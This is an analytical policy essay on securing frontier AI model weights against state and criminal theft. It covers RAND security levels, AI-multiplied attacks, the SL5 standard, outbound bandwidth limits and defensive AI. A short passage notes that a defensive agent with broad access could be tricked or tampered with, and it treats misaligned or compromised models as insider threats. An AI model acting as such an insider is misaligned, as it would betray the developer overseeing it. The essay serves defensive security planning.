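Re-rating does little against state teams that have become faster. In 2024, RAND's experts already judged that OC4 attackers had a good chance of succeeding with every kind of software flaw, so the lists for SL4 or below include the controls against those attacks. But a level describes the chance of stopping a single operation, and a faster team can attempt more of them.

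A developer that will tolerate 0.1 thefts a year by OC4 attackers has to limit their success rate to 5% per attempt if they try twice a year, 1% if they try 10 times, and 0.2% if they try 50 times. A standard of "likely thwart" may therefore be adequate at two attempts a year but far too weak at 50. A commitment that names an attacker class should also specify an expected number of attempts, or a tolerable chance of theft over a given period.

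Ten state operations a year against one company may not require AI. They would take up at most a tenth of a top cyber nation's yearly capacity, based on RAND's estimate of how many OC4 operations such a nation can run. A government that came to see frontier models as strategic could run all ten operations with its existing staff. With AI, it would have to give up fewer other targets to do so.

Moving up a level is the natural response, because each level adds independent layers of defence. Suppose that an OC4 team has a 50% chance of getting through any one layer. With an AI that makes it better at each step as well as faster, the chance might be 70%. (Both figures are invented.)

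| Level | Layers | Success at 50% per layer | Success at 70% per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 2 | 25% | 49% |
| SL4 | 4 | 6% | 24% |
| SL5 | 8 | 0.4% | 6% |

If the team is only faster, moving from SL3 to SL4 cuts its success rate by three quarters, which offsets four times as many attempts. If it is also better at each layer, the developer needs SL5 to get the protection that SL4 used to provide. These figures depend on the layers being independent. A flaw in an operating system that several layers share would let an attacker through all of them, and agents that can easily find such flaws make shared software riskier.

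The multiplier reading also weakens the main reason for doing without SL5, which is that most companies won't be among the few targets of OC5 operations. Suppose a developer at SL3 expects one such operation every ten years, with an 80% chance of success. That adds 0.08 thefts a year to the sum. If AI did enough of the work for attackers to run one operation a year against the developer, the figure would be 0.8, more than all the other thefts combined in the example before AI.

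SL4 might lower that figure a little, but only SL5 is meant to stop such attackers. It is very uncertain how far AI can multiply these operations, since they depend on much more than software. But a developer whose model a leading government would badly want shouldn't assume the operations will stay as scarce as RAND observed in 2024.

### How long it takes to respond

A company can start installing updates faster within weeks, but it can't put up a shielded building that quickly. In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a group of industry and government specialists called the SL5 Task Force, estimated from her own impression that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with some still much lower. If she was right, a developer like the invented one was already among the better protected, and SL5 was at least two levels away.

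The task force has since drafted the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which concentrates on the requirements that take years to meet, such as constructing facilities, buying hardware and training staff. The goal is for developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. Some of the work is outside a developer's control. Chips need security features that keep the weights encrypted even if an attacker has taken over the computer around them, and customers have to persuade the chipmaker to include these features while it is still designing the chip.

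Nevo's proposal is a national programme for the same purpose, a "sprint" of two to three years led by the White House. Nevo argues that if American security depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states tomorrow, the country would still be years from being able to do it. The proposal covers five areas:

| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Software | Auditing the code that AI companies depend on, and rewriting the insecure parts |
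| Hardware | Protecting chips against tampering, and mapping where components come from |
| People | Better background checks, and limits on what any one employee can do |
| Facilities | A feasibility study, small pilot sites, then full data centres |
| Shared operations | Quarterly mock attacks by government hackers, and intelligence about threats |

*After Mythos*, a 2026 policy memo by Rosen and Covino, also recommends a small pilot for running models securely, to find out whether the measures work and what they cost. The pilot sites would run finished models but not train them, so they would be much smaller than a full data centre. In an emergency, they could also hold a model that turned out to be dangerous only after training. The full facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and companies would help run them, much as they do with America's national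 laboratories.

Nevo wants the country to have the option of SL5 without necessarily using it, so that it can keep developing AI at full speed until the need is clear. This is sensible while it is unclear which reading is right. A developer can wait for evidence before re-rating its software controls, because it can make those changes within months. But if it waits for proof that state operations have multiplied before it orders a building, it will be exposed for years. In the invented example, each year of that delay adds two expected thefts.

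Attackers could also improve a lot during a three-year sprint. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models can do reliably would grow about 200-fold in that time. That extrapolation shouldn't be taken literally, but it suggests first building the protections that work however skilled the attacker is.

A limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights is a good candidate because it delays amateurs, state teams and AI agents equally. Copying two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but about six months if the hardware allows only one megabit per second. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* includes such a physical limit to keep the weights in place even if other defences fail. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a related scheme, meant as a step from SL3 to SL4,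 to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

Limits like these have drawbacks. The draft standard would confine the weights to isolated systems within single buildings, and any large transfer between buildings would have to travel on encrypted disks. That could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. RAND's experts also argued heatedly about limiting outgoing data. Some thought it was extremely useful and hardly affected normal work, while others thought it was ineffective and very disruptive. They may partly have had different systems in mind, since a research cluster needs to send out less data than a service with millions of customers.

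### When the stolen model is good at hacking

The sum so far counts each theft as a separate loss, but a thief who takes a model that is good at hacking can use it for the next theft. Suppose each theft leads on average to 0.3 further thefts from other developers. The expected total, including the first theft, is then 1 / (1 − 0.3), or about 1.4. If each theft leads to 0.8 more, the total is 5, and at 1 or more it grows without limit until somebody changes the defences.

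These numbers are invented, and the real figure is probably well below 1, because an attacker also needs targets, time and a way to run the model. But the figure should rise as models get better at hacking. Theft by a state can also produce the attackers that the ceiling reading predicts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that whoever obtained the weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. Criminals who could never have stolen the model themselves would then have it.

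Weight security therefore protects the other restrictions on a model. Anterola and colleagues estimate that, to keep the expected extra damage from cybercrime below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to limit exposure to a model like Mythos Preview to about 1.5% of what open access through an ordinary paid service would create. If a thief published the model, exposure would rise to at least the level of open access, about 67 times as much. The 1.5% figure depends on the researchers' own assumptions and on a rough estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, so the multiple is only an illustration. Still, a company that keeps a model from the public because of its hacking ability has a strong reason to raise its weight security at the same time.

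### AI on the developer's side

A frontier developer can use its best model to look for flaws in its own systems, usually before outsiders have an equivalent model. Fixing those flaws lowers the success rates of both classes of attacker in the formula. It should help most against attacks through software, since it doesn't stop a bribed employee.

Suppose 70% of successful OC3 thefts and 50% of successful OC4 thefts exploit software flaws, and AI lets the developer remove 80% of those routes. The OC3 success rate falls from 2% to about 0.9%, and the OC4 rate from 25% to 15%. Expected thefts fall from 2.5 to about 1.2 a year under the ceiling reading, and from 2.7 to about 1.6 under the multiplier reading. With these invented figures, defensive AI cancels over half of the increase in either case but doesn't bring expected thefts back down to 0.7 a year.

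It is unclear whether defenders can move quickly enough. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new tools sooner, because defenders need evaluations and approvals before changing critical systems, and because large AI companies can have up to billions of lines of code to protect. Rosen and Covino also expect defenders to adapt more slowly without sustained government support. These arguments apply more to a hospital than to a frontier developer, which has the model first, employs people who know how to use it, and can change its own code without waiting for a supplier. But the developer also runs a lot of software and hardware made by other companies, and has to wait for those companies to fix flaws in their products.

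The head start is also shorter than it looks. If open models match a closed one after about seven months, the developer has that long to find and fix the flaws its model can detect. After that, criminals can search for any that remain. States may not have to wait, since they may have good models of their own or have stolen one.

Using AI for defence creates a further risk, because an agent that searches all of a company's systems needs access to all of them. An attacker who tricks or tampers with the agent gains that access too. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised models as a separate kind of insider threat, although their first draft contains no measures specifically against misaligned ones. A developer could reduce the risk by having the agent search a copy of its systems that contains no model weights. No frontier developer seems to have published figures on how much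 harder AI has made its systems to break into, so it would be unwise to lower a security level because of this offset.

### Cost and slower research

The most practical objection to higher levels is that they slow down research. RAND found that SL4 reduces productivity and convenience significantly more than the levels below it. Its experts disagreed especially about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Interfaces that let researchers use the weights without being able to copy them would make the choice easier. Thiergart thinks that strict government-style secrecy, in which people know only what their own task requires, would reduce AI companies' productivity too much to be practical. She also considers American security clearances too slow for them, partly because so many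 of their engineers are foreign citizens.

A company in a race may therefore lose more by protecting its lead than by risking it, depending on how much the security measures slow its research. Suppose a developer is seven months ahead of its rivals and one theft would erase that lead. In the multiplier example, cutting the success rate of state teams to 5% lowers the chance of at least one theft from 95% to 51%, which saves on average about three months of lead a year (44% of seven months). If the measures slow research by 10%, the company loses about 1.2 months a year, so they are clearly worth it. If they slow research by more than about a quarter, the company does better by taking the risk.

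This calculation counts only the company's own lead, but a stolen model also harms society. Nevo argues that companies invest too little in security because they bear only a fraction of that harm. Competition also discourages this investment, and Anthropic gives that as its reason for promising less than it recommends. A requirement that binds every leading developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage at home, but not against foreign rivals who ignore it.

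The objection is much stronger against SL5 than against re-rating. Faster updates and better monitoring are mostly the work of security teams and hardly slow down researchers.

### Levels that never stop rising

Re-rating might also never end. If every new model makes amateurs a little better, each list gets longer every few months, and no company can plan for a level and reach it.

This problem is partly real, but only so many controls can move. Once amateurs are as good as syndicates at every software attack, all the controls against those attacks are in SL1. The lower levels would then differ mainly in how well they guard against insiders and physical intrusion. The scale would be simpler, and SL1 would be considerably more expensive.

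Re-rating security levels only at fixed triggers would also make planning easier than revising them continuously. Anterola and colleagues propose similar triggers for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards against misuse. Their lowest trigger is that a model can complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network. They fix the computing budget in advance, because a model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a larger one. Security levels could be re-rated when an openly published model first completes a simulated network like this, since amateurs can get that model.

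Anterola and colleagues want to avoid acting on one lucky run, so their rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success meets this requirement. Requiring the lower end to be above 5% would work better, because a model would then need three successes in ten runs.

### If open models soon catch up

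Stealing a model seems to gain an attacker little if an open model matches it within months, which is a strong objection to guarding old models. Guarding copies of a public model is pointless, and guarding a model that a public one has fully matched is nearly pointless. A developer could therefore lower a model's security level as open models catch up with it, and spend the savings on securing its newest model.

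The objection is weaker for the newest model, since the developer always has one that is still ahead. At 2.5 expected thefts a year, seven months of exposure means about 1.5 expected thefts per model generation. Seven months is also long enough to matter if the model finds flaws faster than software makers can fix them. A building designed for SL5 can protect successive generations of models, so the short life of each secret is a weak reason not to build it.

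Weight security can't fully protect a technological lead, because a company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose the research insights behind them.

Thiergart replies that theft isn't the only danger. If China caught up or even took a slight lead, it would have less reason to steal American models but much more reason to sabotage them. Sabotage would matter most if AI were doing much of the research on new AI, because a developer that lost weeks then might never make them up. The scenario is speculative, and she doesn't know how long a delay would be decisive. But many protections against theft also protect against sabotage, and the draft SL5 standard is meant to keep models intact and available as well as secret.
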